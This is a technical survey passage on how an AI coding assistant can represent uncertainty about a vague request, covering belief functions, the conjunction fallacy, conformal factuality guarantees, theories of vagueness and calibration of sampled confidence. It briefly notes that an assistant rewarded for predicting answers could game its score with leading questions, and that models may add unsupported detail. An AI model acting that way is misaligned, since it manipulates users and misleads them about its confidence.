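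The main work is assigning samples to cells. A program could ask the model a follow-up question about each S1 sample, such as "In which style?" If a third of them meant the style guide, S3 would rise to .35, the cell for no particular style would fall to .20, and S1 would stay at .55. Ten independent yes-or-no details would produce 1,024 cells, so a designer has to keep only the distinctions that affect what the assistant should do.

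### Separate questions with ordering constraints

Alternatively, the assistant can treat each sentence as a separate yes-or-no question and then correct any answers that break the rule. Suppose the answers are .40 for S1 and .50 for S3. The closest pair by squared distance that satisfies P(S3) ≤ P(S1) is .45 for both. This correction lowers the combined Brier penalty whichever sentences turn out to be true, though sometimes only slightly.

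This approach needs no partition, so it suits an assistant that keeps thinking of new sentences. But .45 is still far from .25, and ordering constraints prevent only some errors. An assistant could give S1 .55 and restructuring .60 without violating any ordering constraint, even though the two are mutually exclusive in the example and their probabilities can't total more than 1. A program would have to find that relation and add it as another constraint.

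### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a third approach in the 1960s and 1970s. Their theory assigns probability, which they call mass, to sets of cells as well as to single cells. If a sample reads "formatting cleaned up", its mass goes to the set {no particular style, style guide} and isn't divided between the two cells. Each sentence gets two numbers. Its *belief* is the total mass on sets contained in its event, and its *plausibility* is the total mass on sets that overlap its event.

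| The user wants... | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up (S1) | .55 | .55 |
| it formatted to the team's style guide (S3) | .25 | .55 |
| formatting in no particular style | 0 | .30 |
| the logic restructured | .30 | .30 |

This describes the samples accurately. They settle how much support formatting has, but they leave S3 anywhere from .25 to .55.

The trouble starts when there are two sources of evidence. Dempster's rule multiplies their masses, gives each product to the cells that both sets share, discards the products where the sets share nothing, and rescales the rest:

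m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − K), summed over all A and B whose overlap is C,

where K is the total of the discarded products. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the standard objection, which carries over easily to the assistant. Suppose one model puts .99 on formatting and .01 on deletion, and another puts .99 on restructuring and .01 on deletion. The only overlap is deletion, with a product of .0001. After rescaling, deletion gets 1. The assistant becomes certain of the destructive reading that both models thought very unlikely.

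Defenders reply that the problem is in the inputs. Each model gave exactly zero to the other's favourite, which means it is impossible, so if both are right, only deletion is left. Ordinary Bayesian multiplication gives the same answer. The usual remedy is to discount each source slightly by moving some of its mass to the set of all cells. If each model moves 1% of its mass, the rule gives about .49 to formatting, .49 to restructuring and .015 to deletion.

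The reply is convincing about this case, but it's uncomfortable that a 1% change in trust makes so much difference. The rule also assumes that the sources are independent, which two language models trained on much the same text are not. An assistant can avoid both problems by using the masses to record what its samples left open, without combining them with the rule. To act, it will usually need single probabilities, so the best default seems to be adding up cells and asking a follow-up question when a sample leaves something open.

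### Why specific guesses are tempting

People often break the ordering rule, even though it is easy to prove. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked people which was more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

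*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) explains it through the way people guess. In the main example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Past applicants with the same choice went to Yale (38%), Harvard (30%), Stanford (20%) and NYU (12%). "Yale" is a sensible guess about where he will go, while "not Yale" is a strange one, although it is much more probable. "Yale or Harvard" (68%) is also fine, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" (70%) sounds bizarre.

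They argue that a good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. The question is a partition, and a guess is more informative the more cells it rules out. A false guess is worth nothing, and the expected value of a guess p is

E(p) = P(p) · J^(share of cells that p rules out),

where J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values being informative. At J = 1 only probability counts and the best guess is "one of the four". Between 2.80 and 10.25 the best guess is "Yale or Harvard", and above 10.25 it is "Yale". No value of J makes "not Yale" the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more probable.

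Linda fits the same formula. Crossing the two traits gives four cells. "Feminist bank teller" rules out three of them and "bank teller" rules out two, so the conjunction is the better guess whenever

P(feminist | bank teller) > 1 / J^(1/4).

If that conditional probability is .8, any J above 2.44 is enough. On this account, people who are asked for the probability of a guess report its quality instead.

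For S1 and S3 on the five-cell partition, the values are .55 · J^(3/5) and .25 · J^(4/5), so S3 has the higher value only if J is above about 52. But if the conversation were full of remarks about the team's style, P(S3 | S1) might be .8, and then a J of about 3 would be enough. S3 could then easily feel like the better answer, even though it can never be more probable than S1.

### How good is this explanation?

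Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar explanation but doubted that people would take a question about probability as a request for informational value. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people judge guesses constantly, and that when people ask everyday questions such as "What's most likely?", they usually want a guess. They accept that some people even bet on the conjunction, which is clearly a mistake.

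Several findings fit their account. In one experiment they cite, people compared how likely a man was to be a scientist with how likely he was to be a scientist who would also win a lottery. The more lottery tickets he held, the more often they ranked the conjunction higher. The fallacy also shrinks when people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Their account predicts this because any exact number is equally informative.

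The lottery result doesn't favour their theory over every rival, though. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the fallacy as random noise in people's probability estimates, and it too predicts more errors when the conditional probability is high. A payment also cut the rate of the fallacy from 58% to 33% in one study, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018). That would make sense if some people had been giving their best guess until they had a financial reason to think about probability, but a third still made the error even with the payment.

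The formula has a flaw that matters for lists of hypotheses: its ranking of two guesses can depend on how finely the other possibilities are divided. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper imagines a golf tournament that Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning and Phil Mickelson 1%, with 1% for everybody else. If "everybody else" is one cell, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" for any J above 1.03. Listing the other players separately raises that threshold without limit. At J = 5, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once there are 157 other players, although Woods and Mickelson have the same chances of winning as before.

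The assistant has the same problem with its catch-all. Splitting "anything else" into two cells raises the J at which S3 beats S1 from about 52 to about 113. Skipper's alternative measures how specific a guess is by log(number of cells in the question / number of cells in the guess). The size of the question then cancels out of any comparison, and S3 beats S1 whenever J is above about 3.1, however finely the assistant divides the catch-all. However, some natural guesses can't be justified at any J. For example, if three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no J makes guessing that one of the top two will win the best guess.

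It may be worth accepting a lower chance of being right in order to give a more specific answer. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory says that people make this trade when they guess. In *Experimenting With Guesses*, Quillien (2025) had people guess the colour of a ball drawn from a box, naming as many colours as they liked. The theory fitted the data well overall. But for a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of a fourth, it predicted that most people would name two colours, whereas they mostly named one or three. In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), Quillien and two colleagues propose that a guess is a compressed summary of the whole probability distribution. On this account, people avoid naming two colours because that would wrongly suggest that one of the tied colours was more likely than the other. They also apply the idea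 to the conjunction fallacy.

The psychology is unsettled, but in all these theories of guessing, a guess is different from a probability. An assistant that asks a model or a user for the "most likely" reading may get an answer chosen partly for its detail. Linnemann and Azhar also point out in *Better Guesses* that a guess can be permissible given someone's current probabilities and still be poor if those probabilities ought to change.

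Training may also push language models to be specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) notes that instructions for rating conversational systems often steer annotators towards specific responses. A model trained on such ratings could learn to add detail that it can't support.

### Choosing how specific to be

An assistant that keeps its probabilities separate from its guesses can deliberately choose how detailed an answer to give. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) studies this choice for factual questions. When asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different full dates, all in 1958. The year was right but the dates were wrong, so "1958" would have been a better answer.

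DRAG is a method that samples several answers to a question and has a model state what they have in common. Its test set has 12,452 questions, each with correct answers listed from fine to coarse, such as "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, and its informativeness shrinks exponentially with each step towards the coarse end. With Google's PaLM 2-M, ordinary decoding was wrong on 50% of questions and DRAG on between 35% and 37%. Methods that let the model say "I don't know" had about the same error rate as DRAG, but they declined to answer up to 20% of the time, compared with only 7% for DRAG. About 20% of DRAG's answers were correct but coarse, compared with 5% for ordinary decoding. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since a model can often guess a country of birth from a name.

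For intents, keeping only what all the samples share can produce a hypothesis that is too general. Samples in which the user wants the team's style and samples in which the user wants four-space indentation have S1 in common. But if one more sample is about restructuring, all the samples share only that the user wants the script improved, which the assistant already knew. This method would need a rule for how many samples it may leave out.

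### Retreating with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, supply such a rule, with a guarantee attached. They start from entailment. Every output y has a set of statements that entail it,

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y},

and y is correct exactly when the truth is in that set. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" has a bigger set than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so it is safer. This lets them use conformal prediction, a statistical method that picks a set large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

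1. Split each answer into separate claims and score the model's confidence in each one.
2. For each of n calibration answers that people have checked, find the lowest cut-off from which upwards all the surviving claims are true.
3. Sort these cut-offs and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate one will accept.
4. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below it.

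With 49 calibration answers and α = .2, the program uses the 40th smallest cut-off. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its own safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the order, so the chance that it is among the lowest 40 is 40/50, or 80%. In general, with n calibration answers, the probability that everything left in the answer is true is at least 1 − α and, under mild conditions, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are bad, but then the program has to delete more.

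Mohri and Hashimoto tried this with GPT-4, checking the answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand. Only about 30% of the biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to 80% by removing about half of the claims. For real search queries, it raised the share of answers without false claims from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter. Because the samples were small, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when they repeatedly calibrated on a random half of the prompts and tested on the rest.

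The guarantee is also an average over requests. If 80% of requests are easy and the assistant is right on 97.5% of them, it can be right on only 60% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns about this and notes that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without strong assumptions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares the original method with an adaptive one on a mix of questions about inventions and landmarks. Both reached the target overall, but only the adaptive one came close to it within each category. A vague request like "tidy up this script" is probably one of the hard ones, so an overall guarantee is of little use to the person who wrote it.

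Deleting claims works for a biography but not for an answer that makes only one claim. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) rewrite the claim instead. They sample 100 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and start with the most common group. They then add the other groups one at a time, most similar first. If the most common answer is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. At each stage, GPT-4o writes a vaguer claim meant to cover the answers in the set and exclude the rest. Calibration determines what share of the samples the set has to cover. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability over the draw of calibration questions, that the error rate stays below a chosen limit.

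Jiang and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and on 4,289 search queries, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA it was close to the lower edge, so the answers were not much vaguer than necessary. Simply telling the model to be less specific worked badly, because it tended to replace names with "someone". They also report higher accuracy than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but that comparison means little because their grading accepts vaguer answers.

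The original sentence does not always entail a vaguer version of it. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to do the rewriting, and it turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into "born in the year 1994", which the original does entail. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate, a new claim that nothing in the original supports. They acknowledge that prompting cannot ensure that each rewrite entails the next, and chose a calibration method that doesn't depend on this entailment.

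More recent work applies the choice of detail to agents' responses and to model training. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) picks the most precise wording that the evidence supports for each claim in an agent's response, but leaves formal guarantees to future work. It also warns that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much detail remains and how much of it is supported. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to choose the level of detail themselves, also without a guarantee. It cautions that these models may give vaguer answers about underrepresented people and places.

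For the user with the untidy script, the possible retreats look like this:

| The user wants... | Probability |
|---|---|
| it formatted to the team's style guide (S3) | .25 |
| the formatting cleaned up (S1) | .55 |
| the formatting or the logic changed | .85 |
| the formatting, the logic or the set of functions changed | .95 |

An assistant that requires a probability of only 50% can stop at S1. One that requires 90% ends up with a sentence that is almost certainly true but useless for deciding what to do. Even S1 can mislead an assistant. If the assistant applies a generic style because S1 is probably true, it fully satisfies only the users who have no particular style in mind, and they account for .30 of the .55.

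## When a hypothesis is vague

We could know exactly what the user wants and still be unable to say whether S4, "the user wants the code made simpler", is true. For example, the user may want the unused functions deleted, which would make the file shorter but leave the code that runs as complicated as before.

"Simpler" clearly covers untangling the logic and clearly doesn't cover changing the indentation, but there are borderline cases in between. Somebody who writes "simpler" has no complete list of qualifying edits in mind, so the right information wouldn't remove the vagueness as it would ordinary ignorance. Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "The user wants the functions sorted" is ambiguous because it could mean that they should go in alphabetical order or, in informal British English, that somebody should fix them. Whoever wrote that sentence meant one or the other, and the assistant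 can split it into two hypotheses and give each a probability.

Philosophers disagree about borderline cases, and their theories lead to different numbers for S4. The table starts from the probabilities in the original example, which are .30 that S4 is clearly true, .10 that it is borderline and .60 that it is clearly false.

| Account | S4 | Not S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sharp boundary | .35 | .65 |
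| Truth on every sharpening | .30 | .60 |
| Expected degree of truth | .35 | .65 |
| Vague partial belief | .30, plus .05 of a different kind | .60, plus .05 of a different kind |

### A boundary that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson holds that a word like "simpler" has an exact boundary, although nobody can know where it lies. Deleting unused functions falls either inside the boundary or outside it. On this view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and the ordinary rules of probability apply. If the boundary is as likely to include deletion as to exclude it, the probability of S4 is .30 + .5 × .10 = .35.

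Hartry Field, who rejects this view, sets out a short argument for it in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Applied to S4, it runs:

1. Either the user wants simpler code or the user does not.
2. If the user does, it is a fact that the user does. If the user does not, it is a fact that the user does not.
3. So there is a fact of the matter.

The same reasoning would prove that there is an objective fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee, even though each step looks harmless. Field calls the hidden boundary "beyond belief". Some factual questions are unanswerable, such as those about certain details of the inside of a black hole, but whether a moderately wealthy man is rich doesn't seem to be one of them.

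Defenders reply that the cases differ, because only physics keeps us from seeing into the black hole, while finding the boundary of "rich" is conceptually impossible. Field answers that they can't consistently say this, because if the boundary exists, our failure to detect it is only a "medical limitation", the lack of a sense we happen not to have.

This account is convenient for a programmer because the mathematics doesn't have to change. However, nobody could record whether S4 was true of a user who wanted deletion, so no amount of data could show that splitting the .10 evenly was right.

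### Truth on every sharpening

A sharpening gives a vague word an exact boundary without changing its clear cases. One sharpening of "simpler" covers any edit that removes lines, and another covers only edits that reduce the number of branches in the logic. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On this view, S4 is true only in the restructuring cell, which has a probability of .30. Its negation is true in the formatting cells and the catch-all, which have a combined probability of .60.

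Field turns a closely related idea into a rule for belief. The degree of belief in a sentence A is the probability that A is determinately true:

Q(A) = P(determinately A).

Q(S4) is .30 and Q(not S4) is .60. They add up to .90, and the remaining .10 is the probability that S4 is borderline. One can also report the interval from Q(A) to 1 − Q(not A), which for S4 is .30 to .40. Field shows that these degrees obey Shafer's rules for belief functions, which the previous section used for samples that left a detail open. A follow-up question about what the user wants could supply such a detail, but it couldn't remove the .10 gap for S4.

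The main attraction of this account is that it preserves classical logic. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, gives the example of a patch of colour on the border between red and orange. Most people would agree that the patch is red or orange, and on this account they are right, even though neither half of the claim is true alone. Similarly, "the user wants simpler code or does not" keeps a degree of belief of 1, although the degrees of belief in its two halves add up to only .90.

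Critics complain that the account is circular, because the admissible sharpenings are those that respect the determinate cases, and determinacy is what the account set out to explain. Field accepts the circularity but thinks it is unreasonable to demand a definition, since nobody can define "not" in simpler terms either. For Field, it is enough to describe how the concept works in a person's thinking: someone who treats a sentence as borderline has degrees of belief in it and its negation that add up to less than 1.

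This seems a good answer to the philosophical complaint, but an assistant's designer still has to decide which sharpenings to admit. Some programmers would say clean formatting makes code simpler to read. Admitting their use of "simpler" as a sharpening would widen the interval from .30–.40 to .30–.95.

### Expected degree of truth

Another approach lets truth come in degrees. If S4 is half true of users who want deletion, its expected degree of truth is

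1 × .30 + .5 × .10 + 0 × .60 = .35.

This calculation goes back to Lotfi Zadeh. *On the Expected Value of Fuzzy Events* credits his 1968 paper with a first approach to the subject. Nicholas J. J. Smith has made the calculation into a theory of belief, in which a person's degree of belief in any sentence is its expected degree of truth. Suppose a man is equally likely to be either of two heights, and "he is tall" is true to degree 0.4 at one height and 0.6 at the other. One should then believe to degree 0.5 that he is tall.

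Smith's main argument is that belief guides action, and a person can have only one overall tendency to act in a given situation. Somebody who meets a possibly dangerous dog can back away slowly or run off screaming, but not both. Vagueness and uncertainty must therefore be combined into a single number. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, adds that degrees of truth explain why people are inclined to call borderline cases both true and false. If "Harry is bald" is half true, calling it true is exactly as correct as calling it false.

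Keefe objects that Smith's formula doesn't allow for differences of judgement. Suppose Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob is a little more willing to call him tall. The formula still gives them the same degree of belief in "Tek is tall", equal to the sentence's actual degree of truth. One reply is that ordinary probability also relies on objective truth values. Keefe answers that in the ordinary case people still supply their own weights for the possibilities, whereas Bob and Cam contribute nothing of their own.

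An assistant could avoid this problem by estimating the degree of truth, perhaps as the share of programmers who would call the deletion a simplification. The .5 would then be measurable, but it would describe how programmers use the word rather than what the user wants.

Smith's account also allows some belief in contradictions. Smith uses the common rule that "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts, so in the deletion cell "the user wants simpler code and does not" is half true, which makes its expected degree of truth .05. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, finds it implausible that a contradiction could deserve any belief. Smith defines valid argument so that contradictions still imply everything, as in classical logic, but Williams points out that a logic that rules out a contradiction can hardly guide someone who is supposed to half believe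 it.

Williams prefers to measure a sentence's degree of truth by the share of sharpenings on which it is true. S4 still gets .35 if half of the sharpenings count deletion as simplifying, but the contradiction gets 0 because it is false on all of them. Dorothy Edgington reaches a similar result by combining degrees of truth as probabilities combine. Either method is better than Smith's rule for an assistant that has to check its sentences against each other.

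### A different kind of partial belief

Schiffer (2003) denies that one number can fully describe how strongly a person believes something. Wright (2006) observes in *Vagueness-related partial belief and the constitution of borderline cases* that people believe many things with less than full conviction, and that most of these have no special connection to vagueness. Schiffer therefore distinguishes standard partial belief, which obeys the rules of probability, from vagueness-related partial belief, which does not.

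MacFarlane illustrates the difference with coins. If two fair coins are about to land, one should believe to degree .25 that the first will show heads and the second tails. Suppose instead that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old, and that somebody half believes the first is shiny and half believes the second is old. Multiplying would again give .25, but it doesn't seem irrational to half believe the combined claim. The person is ambivalent about both words rather than guessing at hidden facts about the coins.

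Schiffer's method gives S4 a standard belief of .30 and a vagueness-related belief of .5 × .10 = .05. Its negation gets .60 and .05, and the four numbers add up to 1, as Schiffer requires.

Schiffer's rules for combining sentences are much weaker. Suppose Tek and Tim are both borderline tall, and someone believes to degree .5 that Tek is tall and to degree .4 that Tim is. The rules give "both are tall" .4. They also give .4 to "Tim is tall and Tek is not", which is absurd if Tek is the taller man. MacFarlane also shows that the rules can contradict each other. Suppose two independent sentences each have .3 of each kind of belief in their favour and .2 of each kind against. The four numbers for their conjunction and its negation should total 1, but they come to .09 + .36 + .30 + .20 = .95.

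MacFarlane nevertheless finds the underlying idea compelling and thinks it needs better rules. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* gives this some support by arguing, against Smith, that two people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can rationally make different decisions. For example, suppose one assistant believes S4 to degree .35 because it gives restructuring a probability of .35 and deletion a probability of zero. Another believes S4 to the same degree because it is certain that the user wants the unused functions deleted, and regards "simpler" as true of that to degree .35. The first has a good reason to ask the user what they want, while the second has nothing to ask and should just delete the functions.

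That is a strong reason not to store only the merged .35. An assistant that keeps the cell probabilities can still tell these two situations apart without Schiffer's unfinished rules. Keefe goes further and doubts that any theory of vagueness should dictate degrees of belief. People sometimes half believe a borderline claim, but they also say that they don't know or that the thing is "sort of" tall.

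### Working out where a speaker draws the line

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman take a more practical approach. Their model doesn't try to settle what makes a vague sentence true. It describes how a listener could work out what a speaker means by a word like "tall", and it treats the word as having a threshold θ that the listener doesn't know. Linglib, a code library of models from linguistics, gives the central formula as

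P(s, θ | u) ∝ P(speaker says u | s, θ) · P(s) · P(θ),

where u is what the speaker said and s is the state of the world. The listener infers the facts and the threshold together. The speaker in the model prefers words that would help a literal-minded listener guess s, but also avoids unnecessary effort:

P(speaker says u | s, θ) ∝ exp(α · [log P(s | u is literally true) − cost of u]),

where α measures how consistently the speaker picks the better option.

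Suppose a user says "I want a big cut to this script". Before hearing this, the assistant thinks the user wants to cut a tenth of the lines (probability .5), a quarter (.3) or half (.2). "Big" means at least θ, and θ is equally likely to be any of these three sizes. The speaker could also have said nothing. With α = 2, a penalty of log 2 for speaking and none for silence, a speaker whose cut meets the threshold calls it "big" with probability 1/(1 + 4T²), where T is the prior probability that the cut is at least θ.

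| Threshold for "big" | T | Chance of saying "big" when it is true | Probability of this threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 1 | .20 | .32 |
| a quarter | .5 | .50 | .40 |
| half | .2 | .86 | .28 |

The middle threshold is the most probable, because "big" would carry no information and seldom be used if it applied to every cut, and would seldom be true if it applied only to the largest. The assistant also learns about the user, because the three possible cuts now have probabilities of .16, .34 and .50. The probability that a cut of a quarter counts as "big" is .32 + .40 = .72, so the degree to which the vague word applies is calculated rather than taken from somebody's intuition.

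The result depends on the settings. With α = 1 and the same cost, the lowest threshold becomes the most probable. A designer would have to fit the settings to how people use the word.

The model also requires a speaker, and the user who asked for a tidy script never said "simpler". The assistant chose that word, so there is no user's threshold to infer. The assistant could use the model to interpret "tidy", or to predict how the user would understand S4 if it appeared as an option in a question.

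### Replacing the sentence with a checkable event

The assistant can avoid the problem by preparing a particular edit and estimating the probability that the user would accept it. Whether the user presses "accept" doesn't depend on a theory of vagueness. Keefe's basketball example supports this approach. If someone picking a team wants the tallest players available, the best explanation of their choice is that they believe one player is taller than another. How far they believe that either is "tall" isn't part of the explanation.

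"Accept" also has borderline cases, since a user might keep half of an edit or undo it an hour later. But here the designer can choose a definition, such as counting an edit as accepted if the user keeps all of it until the end of the session.

The substitute is a different hypothesis, though, and its probability can be very different. Suppose 10% of users want unused functions deleted. Suppose also that 90% of them would accept an edit that did this, and so would 30% of the other users, because they don't mind or don't read it closely. The probability of acceptance is then .9 × .10 + .3 × .90 = .36. An assistant that used .36 as the probability of S5 would badly overestimate how many users want the deletion.

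Acceptance also depends on how well the assistant carried out the edit, so a user who wanted the deletion may reject a version with a bug in it. We can observe acceptance only for edits the assistant shows. S4 covers many edits, including ones nobody has written yet, while each acceptance event covers only one. The vague sentence is still useful for thinking up edits and explaining them to the user, but the probabilities should go on the cells and the checkable events.

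A related option is to keep the sentence but give its words exact meanings before scoring it. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) does this for words about belief. Its system, LaBToM, scores sentences about a character searching a maze for keys, such as "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key." A language model translates each sentence into a formal statement, replacing each word of confidence with a minimum probability, such as .20 for "might", .70 for "likely", .75 for "believes" and .95 for "must". A separate program infers the character's goals and beliefs from its movements and calculates how well they support the formal statement.

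LaBToM's scores correlated at .76 with people's ratings of the same sentences, compared with .52 for the best result from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. A small language model translated 91% of the test sentences correctly, allowing for equivalent wordings, when the formal language had its own terms for words like "believes", but only 42% when it had to write out the comparisons of probabilities itself. This suggests that an assistant should translate "simpler" into a named term and let the designer define that term once, separately.

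The thresholds themselves deserve less trust. Ying and colleagues chose them to fit the ratings. Their program also builds each of the character's possible starting beliefs out of three equal parts, so every starting probability is a multiple of a third, and thresholds of .75 and .95 pick out the same starting beliefs. The scores are also based on a 50% starting chance that each sentence is true, which matches how people seem to give ratings but makes the scores unsuitable as probabilities for an assistant. Ying and colleagues add that people may adjust such thresholds to the context, which the fixed values don't allow.

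For S4, a designer could define "simpler" as "with fewer branches in the code that runs". If all the restructuring edits meet this definition, the probability is .30. Defining it as "with fewer branches or fewer lines" would raise the probability to .40. Either number is easy to defend, as long as the assistant doesn't show the user only the word "simpler" and assume the user has the same definition in mind.

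### When the user has not decided

S3, "the user wants it formatted to the team's style guide", is much more precise than S4, but a user who typed "tidy up this script" may never have thought about styles. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant built on the view, from cognitive science, that people construct their preferences as they are asked about them. In the paper's example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for 12 and later adds "no dairy". The assistant therefore keeps a changing set of goals instead of looking for one fixed goal.

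The classic evidence comes from experiments in which people give conflicting answers when asked about the same preference in two ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, then put a higher selling price on the bet they had turned down. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described an experiment in which students first considered whether they would pay a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number. Students with the highest digits then offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest about $16. Probably neither group had a fixed price in mind beforehand. But Drew Fudenberg and two colleagues found much weaker effects in similar experiments in 2012.

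The economist Charles Plott defends the opposing view, that people have stable preferences but discover them through practice and feedback, so their early answers measure those preferences poorly. Both views can explain why inexperienced people give inconsistent answers. Plott's view also predicts that the answers will settle down with experience, however people are asked. This prediction fits John List's 2003 finding that experienced sports card traders showed little of the usual reluctance to swap an item they had just received.

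A single request could involve some preferences that already existed and others that formed only when the assistant asked. If one of the guests has a dairy allergy, the need to avoid dairy existed before the shopper mentioned it, but the shopper may not have had a preference for vanilla until the assistant asked about flavours. A programmer who has held strong opinions about indentation for years probably has a preference for the assistant to find, while a beginner may not.

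For users who haven't decided, the assistant needs to specify which event it is predicting. Suppose a third of the users in the "no particular style" cell would choose the team's style if the assistant asked. They don't want that style yet, so the probability of S3 is still .25. The probability that a user would answer "the team's style" is .25 + .10 = .35. Both probabilities are correct, but .35 is the relevant one if the assistant is about to ask.

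The .35 also depends on how the question is worded. Listing the team's style first, or describing it as the usual choice, could raise the figure by changing what users decide. An assistant rewarded for predicting answers could therefore improve its score by asking leading questions. A designer can prevent this by setting the question's wording before the assistant gives its probability.

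## Confidence measured by sampling answers

If an assistant samples fifty guesses about what a user wants and thirty are about formatting, its sampled confidence in formatting is .60. This number is only useful if guesses with a sampled confidence of .60 are right about 60% of the time. Most evidence on whether this holds comes from trivia and mathematics, where researchers know the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some language models pass this test well without being trained to. Their explanation also predicts which models may fail.

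### Turning a language model into a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each of several classes. A language model becomes one when we sample many answers to a prompt and apply a collapsing function B, which sends each wording to its semantic class. Write π(k) for the resulting probability of class k, and k* for the most probable class. The model is calibrated relative to B, on a given collection of questions, if

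P(the right answer is in class k* | π(k*) = c) = c, for every c.

Whether a model is calibrated can depend on B. For example, the same model might be calibrated when B groups answers by year but overconfident when B groups them by exact date.

This definition tests only the top class. If the shares for "tidy up this script" are .55 for formatting, .30 for restructuring, .10 for deletion and .05 for anything else, it tests only the .55, and the .10 could be far off. Nakkiran and colleagues also define full calibration, which covers every class, but they expect their explanation to fail there because the model would have to learn too many corrections.

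That is awkward for an assistant, since the reading that could destroy somebody's work is rarely the most likely one. The theory allows a way around this, because B can be any function, including one with just two classes, "deletion" and "anything else". If "anything else" is always the top class, its .90 is calibrated exactly when deletion's .10 is. The experiments did not use two-class functions like this one.

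### Why miscalibration leaves room for improvement

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

Take all the questions on which a model gives its top class .70, and suppose the top class is right on only 60% of them. We could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every answer in the top class by e^τ, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The average loss on these questions changes by

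log(.70 · e^τ + .30) − .60 · τ.

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, and the last term comes from the 60% of questions whose right answer is in the reweighted class. At τ = 0 the slope is .70 − .60 = .10, so a slightly negative τ reduces the loss. The best choice is τ = −.44, which lowers the model's confidence to .60 and reduces its loss by about .023 per question.

The slope at zero is always the confidence minus the accuracy. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no value of τ lowers the loss. If they differ, some small τ lowers it. The main theorem builds on this idea. It states that a model is perfectly calibrated relative to B if and only if no reweighting of the top class lowers its average loss, where τ may depend on the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version: a model is close to calibrated exactly when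 reweighting can lower its average loss only slightly.

### From the theorem to pretraining

The theorem holds for any model and any B, so it can't show that a particular model is calibrated. To apply it to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps, and they prove only weaker versions of them.

One assumption is that pretraining makes every improvement that the model could easily learn. This is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible. Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proved something similar for an idealised training process that always finds the best network in a given family.

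The other step is to show that reweighting the top class is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely it has to start adjusting probabilities before it has written anything. The adjustment turns out to be simple:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^τ − 1) · g],

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes this token next. With τ = −.44, a token that commits the answer to the top class has its weight multiplied by .64. A token that rules the top class out keeps its weight, and one that leaves an even chance is multiplied by .82. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra calculation can do this if the model already has g and its overall confidence. They don't prove that training would find the calculation.

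They conjecture that a base model will be calibrated relative to B if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. This gives some reason to expect calibration from base models that answer directly, but not from models trained with other objectives, or from a model that reasons its way to an answer it couldn't have predicted at the start.

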